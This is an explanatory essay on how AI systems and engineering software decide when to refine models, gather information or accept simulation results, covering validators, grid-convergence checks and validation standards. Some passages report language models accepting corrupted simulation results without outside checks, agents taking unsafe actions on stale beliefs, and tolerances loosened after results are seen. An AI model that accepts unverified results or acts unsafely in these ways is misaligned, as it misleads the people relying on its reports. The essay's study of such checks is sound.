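PIVOT-KG succeeded most clearly in Leduc poker and the eight-update driving test, where it cut regret by 87% with four evaluations. It did worse than uniform querying in the first driving set when it could evaluate only one update, and in Melting Pot when other agents had less time to respond. The main Melting Pot comparison and a test in MetaDrive, a second driving simulator, are too uncertain to show which method is better. In MetaDrive, PIVOT-KG's advantage with two evaluations was 1.89, with an interval from −1.29 to 5.49.

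The Leduc result is the best evidence that choosing carefully which updates to evaluate helps. In the poker and Melting Pot tests, both methods used the same statistical corrections and differed only in which updates they evaluated. In the first two driving sets, uniform querying kept the verifier's uncorrected scores for updates it had not evaluated, so any advantage there could come partly from the corrections. The eight-update test may have the same problem.

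In 97% of the poker and Melting Pot decisions, PIVOT-KG evaluated at least one of the two updates that the low-fidelity and high-fidelity evaluations ranked first. But one high-fidelity evaluation often could not settle the choice, because the noise the algorithm assumed in it averaged 14 times the difference between the verifier's top two scores. This noise figure comes from the algorithm's settings, not a direct measurement.

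In another 30 Leduc decisions, Wang and colleagues let a variant of the algorithm stop early when further evaluation seemed unlikely to help. It used an average of 12,083 simulated hands, 26% fewer than the full 16,384. The updates it chose gained just as much in all 30 decisions, although 30 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

Even the high-fidelity evaluations were simulations, so the experiments show how an AI might decide when to run a better model but do not test whether that model matches the real world.

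### Acting without more information

An AI can sometimes do without more information by choosing an action that is acceptable under every model. In the bridge example, the ring road is at most five minutes slower than the best route, while the bridge could be 15 minutes slower. If the hospital needs the package within 50 minutes, the planner should take the ring road, even though the bridge is faster on average.

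*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents whose stored information may be out of date. Suppose an agent remembers that a folder contains temporary files and plans to delete it. The folder may since have become a link to a colleague's results. The agent lists the plausible states of the world and acts only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise, it looks for a low-risk check that could rule out the dangerous ones, such as finding out who owns the folder.

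Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a simple simulation. An agent that acted on the most plausible state took an unsafe action in 41.2% of cases. With SafeCommit, the agent did so in 2.6% of cases and made only 0.55 checks per case on average. Without checks, SafeCommit was about as safe, but the agent acted in only 47.2% of cases. The main tests always included the true state among the possibilities, which an agent could not count on in practice.

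Waiting can also help if new information will arrive anyway. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until then "quasi-option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 for projects that might irreversibly damage the environment, according to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016). The same idea gives an AI a reason to delay an action it could not undo.

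Delay can also cause irreversible harm. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of climate policy. A government that waits to learn how sensitive the climate is can set a better policy, but the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Studies with realistic figures usually find that this harm outweighs the value of waiting.

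An AI that waits for more information need not wait until its predictions agree. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* describes research on foot-and-mouth disease in which the ranking of control measures became clear fairly early in an outbreak, while predictions of the outbreak's size still differed widely.

### When gathering information is risky

Information can have negative value if gathering it does harm. For example, phoning a driver on the bridge might cause a crash. Suppose the chance is one in a million and the firm considers a crash as bad as two million minutes of delay. The risk is then equivalent to two minutes of delay. Added to the one minute the call takes, that makes three minutes, more than the 2.3 minutes the driver's report would save. If the traffic camera can provide the same information without the risk, the planner should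 use it instead.

These risks add up when an AI makes many queries. If each query has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, 20 queries have an 18% chance of causing it at least once. An algorithm that repeatedly picks the most valuable query therefore needs a limit on total risk as well as on total cost. Liu and colleagues suggest treating safety and privacy as fixed limits in some cases. If they are only weighed against the expected benefit, a large enough benefit can justify any risk.

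A query can also change what the AI is trying to measure. Liu and colleagues point out that questioning another agent may alter its behaviour, so its answer may not show what it would have done otherwise. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* limits its fact-checking component to read-only tools, which cannot change the database or complete a booking.

An agent can get some information only by trying an action. PIVOT-KG can compare an update with the current policy from the same starting state because both runs are simulations. A driving agent on a real road could not test a lane change, rewind the traffic and test the alternative, and a crash during the test would do as much harm as any other crash. Akewar and Ranjan let an agent try reversible changes in a protected copy before making them for real, but require it to establish that an irreversible action is safe before taking it. If the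 agent has no safe way to find out, it postpones the decision, refers it to a person or does not act.

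## Refinement checks in automated engineering

Engineering software can produce a design, simulate it and decide whether to accept it without a person checking each step. In October 2026, two groups published systems in which grid refinement affects that decision. In one, a finer grid reversed some decisions to accept a design. In the other, a program did not accept a simulation because nobody had specified how much the result was allowed to change between grids.

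### Accepting a design from an incomplete brief

*Consequence-Guided Clarification* (Yang and Wang, 2026) deals with topology optimization, which uses a computer to find where to put a limited amount of material so that a structure is as stiff as possible. The usual measure is compliance, the applied force multiplied by the distance the structure moves under it. Lower compliance means a stiffer structure.

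The computer needs exact loads, supports and dimensions, but a brief may leave some of them out. A drawing might show a force near the middle of a beam without giving its exact position. Yang and Wang call each complete version of the problem a reading, and a person lists the possible readings in advance. Five possible load positions and two possible support widths would give ten readings.

For each reading, the computer finds the best design it can, called the reference. The loss of any other design is the fraction by which its compliance exceeds the reference's:

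loss = (compliance of the design under this reading / compliance of the reference) − 1

The full method works as follows:

1. Find a reference design for every reading.
2. Test the designs under every reading that is still possible, and accept one if its loss is at most 5% under all of them.
3. If no design passes, ask about a missing detail. For each possible question, the program works out the largest loss that could remain after the least helpful answer, and it asks the question for which that loss is smallest.
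4. Discard the readings that the answer rules out and return to step 2. If no design passes after three questions, accept nothing.

The commenter's AI would investigate whenever two models recommended different actions. Under this rule, the program asks only if no available design is good enough for every remaining reading.

The rule tests each design under the other readings, because comparing the best result for each reading can hide a costly mistake. Yang and Wang show this with two springs that share one unit of material. If the first spring gets an amount x, its stiffness is x³ and the other's is (1 − x)³. The forces on them are θ² and (1 − θ)², but the brief does not give θ. A spring's compliance is the square of the force divided by the stiffness, so the total is

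θ⁴ / x³ + (1 − θ)⁴ / (1 − x)³

The best choice is x = θ, which makes the total θ + (1 − θ) = 1, whatever θ is. But a design made for one value of θ can perform badly at another:

| True value of θ | Compliance of the design for θ = 0.5 | Compliance of the design for θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 7.93 |
| 0.2 | 3.29 | 1.00 |

If the AI assumes that θ is 0.5 when it is really 0.2, its design is 229% worse than the best one. If it compared only the best achievable compliance, the AI would get 1 for both values of θ and find no reason to ask. But the best compromise, with x at about 0.36, is still 59% worse than the reference for both values, so the AI would have to ask.

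### What the check saved

Yang and Wang tested the method on 36 tasks taken from research papers that had left out some detail of a design problem. The tasks had 134 readings in total. They treated each reading in turn as the intended one and simulated correct answers to every question. The totals below leave out questions about the load's direction and sign and the amount of material, which the program always asked.

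| Method | Questions | Accepted designs that failed a possible reading | Reference designs per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume default values | 0 | 101 of 134 | 1.0 |
| Ask about every detail | 188 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Apply the 5% check to the default design only | 117 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Full method | 105 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Version that postpones some reference designs | 105 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Try one design optimized for all readings first | 75 | 0 | 6.8 |

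The default design failed at least one other reading in 26 of the 36 tasks. Some of these failures came from the way Yang and Wang set up the problems, for example by applying a load at a single point or where the design had no material. When they removed single-point loads and supports and put solid material wherever a load might act, the default design still failed in 20 tasks.

The acceptance check accounted for most of the questions avoided. Applying it to the default design alone avoided 71 questions, and considering other designs avoided 12 more. The rule for choosing the next question avoided no more questions than a fixed order did, but only 11 tasks had more than one detail to ask about.

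Compared with asking about everything, the version that postpones some designs needed about 4.6 extra reference designs for each question it avoided. This took an average of 169 seconds of computing for two-dimensional tasks and 39 minutes for three-dimensional ones. Asking is faster when the client can answer immediately. Whether avoiding a question is worth the extra computing therefore depends partly on how long people take to reply, which the experiment did not measure. Yang and Wang developed the method on the same 36 tasks, so its savings on new ones could be smaller.

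### When a finer mesh changes the decision

Yang and Wang repeated 30 of the tasks (all 29 two-dimensional ones and one of the seven three-dimensional ones) on a mesh twice as fine in each direction. The mesh is the grid of elements that makes up the structure. The finer mesh changed the decision in three of the 30 tasks. The table gives the smallest worst-case loss that any computed design achieved across all the readings.

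| Task | Original mesh | Original mesh, more starting layouts | Finer mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| L18 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| L21 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| L25 | 51.0% | 49.2% | 50.4% |

The middle column covers a test for a different source of error. An optimizer can reach different designs from different starting layouts, so Yang and Wang tried six layouts instead of the usual two.

L18 was close to the 5% limit from the start. In L25, no design suited every reading on either mesh, and the decision changed because of a close call after the program had received an answer. L21 had looked safe on the coarser mesh, where its worst-case loss was 0.0109, less than a quarter of the limit, but the loss rose to 0.1326 on the finer mesh.

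The loss could rise from 1.1% to 5% without changing the decision, but that margin does not estimate how much the loss will change when the mesh gets finer. The six starting layouts could not provide that estimate either, because they all used the original mesh and shared any error it caused. Because the loss compares two compliances, it is also sensitive to a change in either one. If refinement raised the accepted design's compliance by 12% and left the reference unchanged, the loss would jump from 1.1% to 13.2%. Yang and Wang do not trace the jump in L21 to a specific cause.

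A rule that refined the mesh only for close calls would probably have tested L18 and L25 but missed L21. The finer-mesh result may also change with further refinement, since two meshes are too few to measure the observed order of convergence. If the loss converged at second order, Roache's safety factor of 3 would give a range of 1.1% to 25.4%, which includes the 5% limit. A third mesh would show whether the loss is converging.

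The references add another source of error because they are only the best designs the computer found, so the true loss could be larger than the calculated one. Better references raised the loss of three accepted L18 designs to just over 5%. Yang and Wang also calculated a lower bound on the compliance that any design could achieve. Using this bound instead of the references gave a guarantee, but the program could then accept a design in only 37 of the 134 cases.

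### A validator that can refuse

*CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system that runs fluid simulations from requests in ordinary language. A small language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, turns the request into settings, interprets the results and proposes the next action from a fixed list. A separate program, the validator, applies numerical checks that the researchers have registered for that type of flow. The validator can refuse the proposed action, and it alone decides whether to accept the simulation.

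One run simulated gas entering a channel at three times the speed of sound and meeting a step in the floor. The user asked how sensitive the result was to numerical settings.

1. A simulation with 4,032 cells passed its checks.
2. The language model proposed a finer grid. The validator approved, and the system ran the simulation again with 16,128 cells, half as far apart in each direction.
3. The finer simulation also passed its checks, so the language model proposed accepting the result.
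4. The validator refused because nobody had registered a cross-grid tolerance, the largest acceptable change between grids. The run ended as inconclusive.

The checks included whether the simulation conserved mass and kept pressures positive. Two simulations can pass all of these checks and still give different answers. If the researchers had registered a limit on the change in a particular pressure, such as 2%, the validator could have applied it. Without a limit, refusing was right, but the system still could not answer the user's question after running both simulations.

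To test the arrangement, Oza and colleagues took records of a successful simulation and changed one entry in each, for example to show that the solver had not finished. The language model had access to the changed entry in 13 of these records. Without the check results, it accepted 12 of the 13 in all three attempts, while the full system accepted none.

This is good evidence for computing the checks in code, but weaker evidence that the validator's power to refuse an acceptance matters. When the language model could see the check results, it never proposed accepting a simulation that had failed one, so the validator had no unjustified acceptance to block. A simple rule with no language model reached the same verdicts as the full system. The two setups also used different instructions, and a more capable model might judge better by itself.

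### Other simulation agents in 2026

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models choose simulation settings such as grid resolution and time step. The models had to get close enough to a reference solution on 11 physics simulators without using more computation than necessary. Their first guesses succeeded 45% to 62% of the time. With up to ten attempts, each followed by a comparison with a finer simulation, success rose to 66% to 81%. However, the models used on average 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as a program that tried the settings in order. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend letting the language model call such a program. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

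A grid check can also miss large errors if the two grids are too similar. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each simulation with one on a finer mesh and calls for a fuller study if a result changes by more than 5%. But the second mesh is only about 10% finer near walls and 5% finer elsewhere. Even with a refinement ratio of 1.1 throughout, a 5% change would imply an error of about 24% for a second-order method. *Pressure demand and solute replacement in a collagen-plugged bioreactor* (2026) used a larger ratio of 1.185 between its two finest grids and still described its error estimate as only indicative.

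AI CFD Scientist also has a language model inspect pictures of the flow. This check caught 14 of 16 planted failures, but only two of the four simulations that had stopped too early, since a picture of an unfinished flow can look complete.

In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), a second AI agent reviews the work of the first, and one of its four reviews covers mesh convergence. Work that fails goes back to the agent responsible. The reviewer has different instructions but the same evidence, so both agents may make the same mistake.

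Two further studies compare agents with and without outside checks. In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 30 tasks on wind around buildings. Working alone, it delivered well-organized files for nearly all 30 but earned credit for its numerical results on only 6. With checks run outside the model, it earned that credit on 17. The full set of 200 tasks includes grid convergence studies, but these 30 did not include any.

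Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, added automatic checks of whether a problem has a stable solution, whether the method converges and how large the error could be. On 72 tasks from outside scientists, the success rate was 89% with the checks and 53% without. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the convergence check, and Yang, the sole author, designed the system being tested.

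### Fixing tolerances in advance

Anyone who sets a tolerance after seeing the result can choose one that the result meets. The L18 designs, with a loss of just over 5%, would pass if someone raised the limit to 5.1%. Loosening the limit from 1% to 20% would also cut the number of questions in Yang and Wang's test from 136 to 92, which could tempt the people answering them to loosen it. Oza and colleagues recorded their limits for nozzle simulations before the first run and ruled out relaxing them to let a run pass.

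They set the limits for another simulation, of flow around a cube, only after seeing the data. The average drag had settled to within 0.1%, but the sideways force was still swinging more and more widely. Its average size in the second half of the test period was 2.10 times that in the first, above their limit of 1.25. Any limit below 2.10 would have led to the same rejection, so setting it late made little difference here. If the ratio had been 1.3, nobody could have been sure that they had chosen 1.25 for a good reason. Their choice of what to measure did affect the result, because a test of drag alone would have passed.

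Keeping the tolerance outside the language model matters because the model may apply it inconsistently, while code that compares the same number with the same limit returns the same result every time. When Oza and colleagues gave their model the same cube data three times, it twice concluded that the flow was still developing and once that the simulation was unstable. Without the check results, the model accepted an unsettled nozzle simulation in two of five attempts.

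Even when a tolerance is fixed in advance, it is more useful to limit the estimated error than the change between grids. Before using the nozzle settings, Oza and colleagues tested them on four grids and required the last refinement to change the results by less than 0.5%. The exit pressure was 53.14, 52.78, 52.57 and 52.43 kilopascals on successively finer grids, so the last change was 0.27% and passed. But the last refinement ratio was only 1.25, so with first-order convergence the remaining error would be four times the last change, or about 1.1%. These pressures converge more slowly than that, so the error is probably larger.

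Fixed checks can also contain mistakes. In one session, CFD Forge's validator mistook a routine start-up message for a fatal error and rejected a sound simulation. After the researchers corrected the check, the same results passed without a new run. A missing check or a tolerance that is too loose could instead let a bad result through.

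## When all the models agree and are wrong

A refinement study cannot test a model's equations, because the coarse and fine runs use the same ones. If the equations leave out something important, the results can converge just as smoothly to a wrong answer.

### Converging on the wrong answer

Engineers have studied this closely for air flowing over a smooth hump on the floor of a wind tunnel. The flow separates from the surface behind the crest and reattaches to the floor further downstream, leaving a pocket of air that circulates backward, called a separation bubble. Engineers usually calculate such flows with the Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS) equations, which describe the average flow but not individual eddies, so a set of formulas called a turbulence model has to supply the eddies' average effect.

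The Turbulence Modeling Resource's *2D NASA Wall-Mounted Hump Separated Flow Validation Case (no plenum)* compares results from two independently written codes with the experiment. The resource also gives both codes' results for a second turbulence model. Positions in the table are fractions of the hump's length, measured from its front edge.

| | Flow separates | Flow reattaches | Length of bubble |
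|---|---|---|---|
| Spalart-Allmaras turbulence model | 0.661 | 1.26 to 1.27 | about 0.60 |
| SST turbulence model | 0.654 | 1.25 to 1.27 | about 0.61 |
| Experiment | 0.665 | 1.10 | about 0.44 |

The hump is 420 millimetres long, so the real bubble was about 183 millimetres long and the simulated ones were 250 to 260. The two codes' reattachment points differ by at most 0.02 hump lengths, but both are at least 0.15 hump lengths from the experimental one. These results come from the second-finest grid, without a thorough grid study, so some discretization error may remain. That error could explain the whole gap between the simulations and the experiment only if it were almost the same in both codes.

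The turbulence models are the more likely cause. According to the Turbulence Modeling Resource's *2DWMH*, they tend to underestimate the turbulent stress between the bubble and the main flow. Eddies in the real flow mix fast air into slow air there, so it reattaches sooner than the models predict.

Agreement between codes is still useful for verification. In *Second-Moment RANS Model Verification and Validation using the Turbulence Modeling Resource Website*, Eisfeld, Rumsey and Togiti put another turbulence model into three codes and ran simpler flows on five successively finer grids. The codes approached a common solution for each flow, so all three probably implemented the same equations correctly.

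Verification should still come first. Park (2024), in *Adapt Technical Focus Group*, explains that engineers can measure modelling error only once they have controlled discretization error. Otherwise, a coarse grid might hide a bad model's errors or make a good model look bad.

A wrong model can converge better than a right one. Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation*, simulated a set of vortices breaking down into turbulence. When they left all the turbulence to a turbulence model, the predicted energy was badly wrong, but the numerical uncertainty was at most 3.3% except while turbulence was starting. When they simulated the eddies directly, the modelling error was small, but the numerical uncertainty reached 8.4%, even on a grid with eight times as many cells. An AI that trusted whichever model converged best would have chosen the wrong one.

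### Comparing a simulation with a measurement

ASME's V&V 20 standard gives a way to estimate the error in the model itself. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, starts with the comparison error, E, which is the simulated value S minus the measured value D:

E = S − D

Part of E comes from the model. The rest comes from numerical error, from errors in the simulation's inputs and from errors in the measurement. If these three are independent, their combined uncertainty is

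u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

and the model's own error probably lies within E ± u_val. A refinement study supplies only u_num.

Suppose the route planner's level 3 predicts 42 minutes for the ring road, but the firm's vans take 48 minutes on average at that hour. E is then −6 minutes. The firm puts the standard uncertainty at 0.5 minutes for the computation, 1.5 for inputs such as speeds and traffic-light timings, and 1 for the measured average, so

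u_val = √(0.25 + 2.25 + 1) = 1.87 minutes

If the combined error is normally distributed, doubling u_val gives an interval with about 95% confidence, which means the model underestimates the journey by between 2.3 and 9.7 minutes. Finer steps would hardly narrow this range, because removing all the numerical uncertainty would only reduce u_val to 1.80. At level 3 the ring road comes out three minutes faster than the bridge, so an error of this size could reverse the choice unless the model underestimates the bridge by a similar amount. The firm should therefore time vans on both routes.

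Pereira and colleagues applied the standard to the drag on a cylinder, which has a measured coefficient of 0.98. They varied how much of the turbulent energy they left to the turbulence model. The last column shows the range after adding and subtracting the uncertainty.

| Energy left to the turbulence model | Simulated drag | E | Uncertainty | Range for the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | +27.1% | ±1.5% | +25.6% to +28.6% |
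| 50% | 1.04 | +5.7% | ±32.2% | −26.5% to +37.9% |
| 25% | 0.93 | −5.4% | ±3.9% | −9.3% to −1.5% |

The first model is clearly wrong. The other two differ from the experiment by almost the same amount, but the comparison limits the third model's error much more tightly than the second's, which could be as large as 38%. A small difference from experiment is weak evidence of accuracy when the uncertainty is large. *Validation methodologies for turbulent variable density flows* (2023) warns that such ambiguous predictions automatically fall within the acceptable range.

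Pereira and colleagues attribute the remaining differences from experiment to conditions they could not reproduce exactly, such as turbulence in the incoming air. If that explains the difference in the third row, the uncertainty given there is too small, because it should have covered errors in the inputs.

The V&V 20 comparison estimates the model's error, and Dowding, Eça and Roache (2020) emphasize that it is not a pass-or-fail test. Someone still has to judge whether an error of that size matters for the decision.

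### Model error or a wrong parameter?

If a model has a known error, one can try to correct for it. In 2001, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a method that includes the error as a separate term, the model discrepancy. In a simplified form,

measurement at x = model's prediction at x with parameters θ + δ(x) + measurement error

Here x is the set of conditions, such as the length of a route, and δ(x) is the discrepancy, the error that would remain even if the parameters had their true values and the computer solved the model exactly.

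The difficulty is that a wrong parameter and a discrepancy can have almost the same effect on the data. Suppose the firm's model multiplies distance by a fixed number of minutes per kilometre. Its vans take 20 minutes on average for 8 kilometres, 24 for 10 and 28 for 12. There are at least two explanations:

- The vans take 2.4 minutes per kilometre, and the model leaves nothing out.
- The vans take 2 minutes per kilometre, and the model leaves out 4 minutes spent parking.

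The first explanation predicts 19.2, 24 and 28.8 minutes. It is never wrong by more than 0.8 minutes, an error that could easily go unnoticed if individual journeys vary by several minutes. But for a 30-kilometre route, the first explanation predicts 72 minutes and the second explanation predicts 64. If an outside courier guarantees delivery in 68 minutes, the two explanations lead to different choices.

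A finer computation would not separate the effects of driving speed and parking time. The firm could instead measure driving speed directly, time the parking or collect data on longer routes. In 2014, Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan used a simple simulated machine to show that if the discrepancy between model and reality is ignored, more data reduce the uncertainty in the parameter estimates without making them less wrong. Adding a discrepancy term with nothing known about it does not solve the problem either, because the term can absorb almost any error in the parameters. Realistic information about what the model leaves out helps.

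Errors can also cancel. In the cylinder simulations, the region of backward flow behind the cylinder was 0.51 diameters long with all the energy left to the turbulence model, 1.12 with half and 1.73 with a quarter. The measured length was 1.51, so a setting between half and a quarter would match it best. Pereira and colleagues warn against concluding that this setting is better than a more detailed one, because the match comes from errors with opposite signs, which might not cancel in another flow.

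Errors in a model's form and uncertainty about its parameters go with the model from the validation test to the application, so Sandia National Laboratories calls them "traveling" uncertainties. An AI that reuses a model for a new decision therefore takes on the model's discrepancy from reality, which may be larger under the new conditions.

### Other causes of false agreement

Models that look different may share an assumption. When air flows along a square duct, it also circulates slowly in the corners. Eisfeld and colleagues found no sign of this circulation with the Spalart-Allmaras and SST turbulence models. Both assume that turbulence acts like extra viscosity, which rules out the differences in turbulent stress that drive the circulation. A third model, which calculates each stress separately, predicted the circulation and came much closer to the measured wall friction.

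Models can also agree with experiment in ordinary conditions but all be wrong in extreme ones. *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* (2024) tested several turbulence models on an aircraft with its flaps extended. At angles of attack up to about 7 degrees, every model predicted lift and drag to within 5% of the measurements. At larger angles, they all underestimated lift and overestimated drag, so averaging their predictions would not have removed the error.

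An AI's models may share data as well. If all three of the planner's levels take the bridge's position from one outdated map, they will all make the same mistake, just as language models from different developers often give the same wrong answer. The levels may also share a mistaken interpretation of the goal.

Neighbouring levels may also be too similar, like two grids with a refinement ratio close to 1. The planner has no such ratio, but it can check whether the finer level adds anything that could affect the choice. Adding street names to its map, for example, would leave its estimates unchanged, so their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

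All the models may also be too coarse to represent the deciding fact. Suppose a level crossing closes the ring road from 8:05 to 8:13. Models that check the road every 60, 30 or 15 minutes, starting on the hour, will all show it as open. Their estimates may agree exactly, and only a much finer model, such as one that checks every five minutes, will include the closure. Three identical results could therefore mean either that the models capture everything important or that they all omit the same fact.

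### When added detail makes a weather model worse

Refining a model can make it worse before it makes it better, as happens with simulations of thunderstorms. The rising air in a storm cloud is typically a few kilometres across or less, so a weather model with grid cells 50 kilometres wide cannot represent individual clouds. It uses a formula, called a convection parameterization, to estimate the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell. A model with cells much narrower than the clouds can simulate the rising air directly.

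Neither the traditional cloud formula nor direct simulation works well at grid spacings of roughly 1 to 10 kilometres, which meteorologists call the grey zone. The formula assumes that each grid cell contains many clouds, but at these spacings a cell may contain only one or part of one. If the modeller switches the formula off, the grid is still too coarse to simulate the clouds properly, but if it stays on, the model may count the same storm twice, once through the formula and once through the simulated air currents.

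In 1997, Morris Weisman, William Skamarock and Joseph Klemp simulated lines of thunderstorms without the formula, on grids with spacings from 1 to 12 kilometres. The 4-kilometre grid reproduced much of the large-scale structure and development seen on the 1-kilometre grid. On coarser grids, the storms developed too slowly and their circulation eventually became too strong. A modeller who moved from a 50-kilometre grid with the formula to a 12-kilometre grid without it could therefore get a worse forecast of these storms despite using much more computation.

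This creates two risks for a convergence test. Results may appear to converge across a series of coarse grids that all use the formula, even though finer grids would change them. Or the forecast may get worse at the next level, and someone may wrongly conclude that the coarse model was right. Modellers have developed "scale-aware" formulas that contribute less as the grid gets finer, so the model can shift gradually from one approach to the other.

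Similarly, in the cylinder simulations, reducing the turbulence model's share of the energy from 25% to 15% increased the errors on the two coarsest grids, because those grids could not represent the extra eddies. Physical detail and grid resolution have to increase together. An AI that added individual drivers to its traffic model but kept hourly time steps could make the same mistake.

### Choosing the most overestimated option

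Even if a model is right on average, choosing its highest-rated option favours options that it overestimates. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a van can take any of ten routes that each really take 40 minutes, and the planner's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The shortest of the ten estimates will be 35.4 minutes on average, so the van will arrive an average of 4.6 minutes later than predicted. With two routes the average delay is 1.7 minutes, and with a hundred it is 7.5.

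Choosing among these ten routes does no harm, since they all take the same time. But suppose a motorcycle courier would certainly take 38 minutes. The planner should use the courier, yet about 95% of the time at least one route will have an estimate below 38 minutes, so the planner will send the van and lose two minutes.

A finer model will not correct this if it has the same errors, because it will also underestimate the chosen route. If its errors are independent, its estimate for that route will average 40 minutes. The planner should therefore re-estimate its chosen option with an independent method before comparing it with the courier. If it re-estimates all ten routes and again picks the shortest estimate, that estimate will also tend to be too low.

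Smith and Winkler recommended adjusting each estimate according to how reliable it is. Suppose true times vary around 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, and the planner has these two estimates:

| Route | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New road | 34 min | 6 min | 38.8 min |
| Familiar road | 36 min | 1 min | 36.4 min |

The adjustment keeps only a fifth of the new road's apparent advantage over an average route (9 / (9 + 36)), but nine tenths of the familiar road's (9 / (9 + 1)). The familiar road is then the better choice. The adjustment requires an estimate of how large the planner's errors usually are, which can come from past journeys but not from refinement alone.

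### What different checks catch

A structurally different model can reveal an assumption that the other models share, as it did in the square duct. But it may have its own faults, and the disagreement does not show which model is right. On the hump, Eisfeld and colleagues found that the third turbulence model predicted a bubble of about the right length, but made it too thick and its backward flow too slow. ERCOFTAC's *UFR 3-34 Evaluation* concluded that every model it tested, including one of this third type, considerably overestimated the bubble's length. A check on length alone might pass or fail the model, depending on the tolerance, and would miss the errors in thickness and backward flow.

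Comparing the models' intermediate results can reveal differences that don't show in their final answers. The High Lift Prediction Workshop's *HLPW5 Overall Summary* (2024) reports that different codes generally agreed on air speeds at the test points, but that their values for turbulent viscosity diverged closer to where the flow separated. Two of the planner's models might similarly predict the same journey time, one because it assumes slow traffic and the other because it assumes a long wait at the lights. Their predictions would then differ if traffic changed.

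Observations can catch an error that every model shares if the test conditions bring it out. ASME distinguishes the conditions in which engineers have validated a model from those in which they intend to use it. A traffic model that works on a quiet Sunday morning may fail at rush hour. The aircraft simulations would have passed a test at 5 degrees but failed at larger angles. Measurement noise can also hide an error large enough to reverse the decision.

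Held-out cases, which the modellers have not used to build or adjust the model, catch errors that tuning has hidden. For a challenge on air flow over a model hill, Virginia Tech asked teams to submit their predictions in April 2024, before the organizers released the measurements, so nobody could adjust a turbulence model to fit them. But if the held-out cases resemble the training data, they can miss a failure in new conditions. They also stop being held out once developers use the results to choose or improve their models.

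Monitoring after the decision can catch changes that nobody tested for, including how people respond to the AI's actions. Zou gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. On the road, the car has to keep checking that those conditions hold and, if they don't, work out how that affects safety. But monitoring may come too late for an irreversible decision.

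Comparing predictions with outcomes also reveals little about the options the AI rejected. Suppose the planner estimates that the bridge takes 45 minutes when it takes 38, and correctly estimates that the ring road takes 42. It will always choose the ring road, and every van will arrive when predicted, but the firm will lose four minutes on every journey. To find the mistake, the firm has to send an occasional van over the bridge when a delay would do no harm.

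### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The amount of checking that makes sense depends on what happens if the decision is wrong. ASME's V&V 40 standard, published in 2018 for simulations of medical devices, works as follows:

1. State the question that the decision-maker has to answer and how the model will help to answer it. The standard calls the model's role its context of use.
2. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could do.
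3. Set a goal for each of 13 credibility factors. A higher model risk generally calls for more demanding goals.
4. Gather the evidence and judge whether it is sufficient for this use.

Discretization error is only one of the 13 factors. Others include the model's form, the quality of its inputs, the comparison with test results, and how closely the tests resemble the intended use. A refinement study therefore cannot meet the standard by itself, however well the results converge.

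The firm could need different evidence for the same planner, depending on the delivery. A rough comparison with last month's journeys might be enough for office supplies, but a donor organ might require tests in the same traffic conditions and independent estimates of both routes. The firm could also reduce the model's influence by having a dispatcher check live traffic before the van leaves. ASME (2026) lists regulators among the standard's intended users because manufacturers can submit simulation results as evidence about their products.

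NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. During that flight, engineers used a model called Crater to assess damage from a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than those in the model's test data. Under the standard, engineers rate the evidence for a model from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including verification, validation and the quality of the input data. Reporting the factors separately prevents a high score for verification from hiding a low one for validation. The standard also covers how much the model influences a decision and how bad the consequences of that decision could be.

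Standards for machine learning are less developed. An ASME subcommittee, VVUQ 70, covers machine learning in engineering models. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI models that provide evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. As in V&V 40, developers define the model's context of use, assess its risk based on its influence and the consequences of an error, and then plan how to show that it is credible.

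Both the medical-device standard and the draft guidance assume that someone defines the model's use before gathering evidence. The AI in the commenter's proposal would instead choose a model for each problem, possibly for a use that nobody had tested. It would have to assess the stakes and the relevance of past tests each time, and a mistaken model could make it underestimate both.
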